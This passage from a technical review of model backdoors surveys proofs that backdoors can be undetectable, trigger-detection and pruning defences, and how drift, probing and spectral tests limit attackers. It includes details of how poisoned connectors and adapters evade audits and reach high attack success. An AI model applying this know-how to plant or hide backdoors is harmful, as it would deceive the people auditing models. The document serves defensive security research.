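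Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, come closer to the models people download. They start with an already trained image classifier and compare two modified versions of it. One has random noise added to some of its weights, and the other has the same kind of noise plus a faint pattern that carries the backdoor. Telling them apart is at least as hard as deciding whether a set of samples came from

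$$\mathcal{N}(0, I) \quad \text{or} \quad \mathcal{N}(0, I + \theta vv^\top)$$

where $v$ is an unknown direction with few nonzero entries and $\theta$ is small. This problem is called sparse PCA detection, and researchers believe that no efficient algorithm can solve it when $\theta$ is small enough.

Choudhary and colleagues tested the attack on three architectures and three datasets. On the CIFAR-10 image dataset, the attack succeeded 93.5% to 99.6% of the time. Three detectors that try to reconstruct the trigger averaged an advantage of 0.12 across the nine combinations of architecture and dataset, which means they would be right about 56% of the time if half the models were backdoored. None of these detectors compares the suspect model with its parent.

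### Detecting or disarming a backdoor in use

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study an easier task, in which the defender has a particular input and must decide whether it is the trigger. They formalise it as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function $f$ from a known class.
2. A random draw from that distribution determines the trigger, $x^*$.
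3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must differ from $f$ at $x^*$ and on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and has to say which.

The defender never receives a clean copy to compare with. With unlimited computing power, the best guaranteed chance of winning is

$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(d\varepsilon)\right)$$

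where $d$ is the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which its functions can assign every possible combination of yes and no answers. If $d$ is a million, the defender can win reliably only when the backdoor affects far fewer than one input in a million.

To check an input for a backdoor trigger, the defender repeatedly trains a new model on a small random sample of the suspect model's answers. If the backdoor is rare enough, most samples don't include it, so most of the new models give the original answer. The defender flags the input if the majority disagrees with the suspect. This works best on very rare backdoors, which a leakage test is likely to miss.

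The method is efficient if the class is efficiently learnable. Christiano and colleagues prove that polynomial-size circuits have no efficient defence if one-way functions and efficient obfuscation exist. For decision trees with uniformly random inputs, the defender needs no new training and only has to check whether the input reaches an unusually deep leaf.

These positive results depend on the trigger being random. A real attacker chooses the trigger, and an auditor rarely has an input containing the trigger before deployment.

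A defender can also try to disarm a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a method that averages a model's output over noisy copies of each input, which guarantees that a small perturbation cannot change the output much. The guarantee fails if the perturbation is large compared with the noise, and adding more noise makes the model less accurate. The guarantee also applies only to models that output a bounded number, not to models that write text.

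Pruning 40% of Wang and colleagues' image-poisoned connector reduced attack success to 4% for images, 15% for audio and 25% for text, but also lowered a measure of caption quality from 0.185 to 0.165. Pruning 30% had almost no effect on the attack. The experiment didn't include an attacker who had prepared for pruning.

### Which references escape the theorems

The undetectability theorems concern a defender who compares a model with the range of models that honest training could have produced. A defender who has the exact expected file can instead compare the two files bit for bit, which detects any change.

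Training that anyone can repeat bit for bit also leaves one possible honest result, but only if the defender can trust the random numbers. The white-box backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues use the declared algorithm and data and change only the randomness. If the publisher supplies those altered numbers in the training record, a perfect replay will reproduce the backdoored weights. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client supply the randomness, that the trainer prove it was sampled correctly, or that several servers, at least one of them honest, generate it jointly. None of these measures protects against a publisher who also chose the data or designed the training recipe.

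Training records can help even when they don't allow an exact replay. Christiano and colleagues point out that, in their impossibility proof, a defender who had the secret key the attacker used to build the function could easily detect the trigger.

The theorems still apply when the defender has only the parent model for comparison. Subtracting known weights is reversible, so a test that uses $\Delta W$ has no more information than one that uses the suspect's weights and the parent's. The theorems also apply when the defender has clean fine-tunes, because in the white-box setting of Goldwasser and colleagues, the defender already has the training data and can train as many honest models as time allows.

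The same reasoning applies to Choudhary and colleagues' construction, in which both versions are the parent plus noise. After subtracting the parent, the defender must still distinguish plain noise from noise that contains a faint pattern, which they assume is hard.

Subtraction still reveals that somebody added noise. Choudhary and colleagues count the noise-only version as clean because it classifies every input as the parent does, and they say it need not resemble anything that honest training produces. A defender could reject every component with unexplained noise of this kind. This would also reject harmless noise-only versions, but honest publishers have little reason to release those. The theorem doesn't show that the backdoored classifier would be hard to distinguish from real fine-tunes.

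### Does passing several tests cost the attacker anything?

None of these theorems covers the ordinary connectors and adapters in this audit, because those components have no frozen random layer of the required kind, no obfuscation and no deliberately added noise. A backdoor in one of them may be hard to find, but nobody has proved that it must be.

For a linear connector, it is possible to calculate how much several tests together restrict the attacker. Suppose that a drift test limits $\lVert \Delta W \rVert_F$ to $\rho$, and that clean-set probing limits the root-mean-square change in the output to $\tau$. As before, $e_k$ are perpendicular directions in the encoder's feature space, and $\lambda_k$ is the average squared component of clean features along $e_k$. If the attacker's input has features $z = \sum_k a_k e_k$, and the bias is unchanged, then

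$$\lVert \Delta W z \rVert \leq \min\left(\rho\,\lVert z \rVert,\;\; \tau\sqrt{\sum_k \frac{a_k^2}{\lambda_k}}\right)$$

In the earlier example, the attacker's features extended 0.5 in a direction where ordinary features extended only 0.01. With $\rho = 4$ and $\tau = 0.02$, fine-tuning can move the output by up to 2 under the drift test, and probing lowers this limit to 1. If the defender adds synthetic features that raise the typical component in that direction to 0.1, the limit falls to 0.1.

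An attacker who knows the tests still can't exceed these limits. But even a small movement within them can change what the language model writes. Wang and colleagues also made a clean connector produce the target sentence by optimising inputs directly, so the calculation limits only what the fine-tuning added, not everything an attacker can do.

Experimental evidence that these backdoors reduce accuracy is mixed. The classifiers of Choudhary and colleagues lost between 1.5 and 8.5 percentage points of accuracy on clean inputs. A defender who has the parent could measure this, since with 5,000 labelled images for each model, a fall from 95% to 93.5% is about three standard errors. The same measurement would distinguish the backdoored version from the noise-only one, if the noise-only version really classifies every input as the parent does. These results don't contradict the theorem, which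 describes what happens as the layers become ever wider and sets no limit for networks of the sizes tested.

There are signs that avoiding detection can weaken the trained behaviour in language models too. When Lelle's phrase probes no longer included phrases close to the trigger, the poisoned adapters they missed had backdoors that were also unreliable for the attacker. In Minder and colleagues' diluted mixtures, some models learned the false facts less well, but those trained to give harmful advice kept most of that behaviour.

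Other attacks, like the one on Khilar's scan, evaded a test with little or no apparent drawback. Bogdanov and colleagues describe a study of face-recognition networks in which researchers altered the final layer so that the network no longer recognised a chosen person. The researchers found that the rank and singular values of the weights could expose the change, then showed how to evade those tests.

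Wang and colleagues' connector stayed close to the clean one but still had an attack success rate above 99% for several kinds of input. They tried various settings of the training objective on a small validation set and chose the one with the highest attack success rate. They didn't report how the other settings compared, so it is unclear whether requiring the connector to stay closer to the clean one would have weakened the backdoor.

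None of these experiments required a single component to pass tests of drift, spectral pattern, clean-set behaviour and leakage together. To measure how much that requirement would limit an attacker, a researcher could add the tests one at a time and record how often the backdoor still works among the components that pass.
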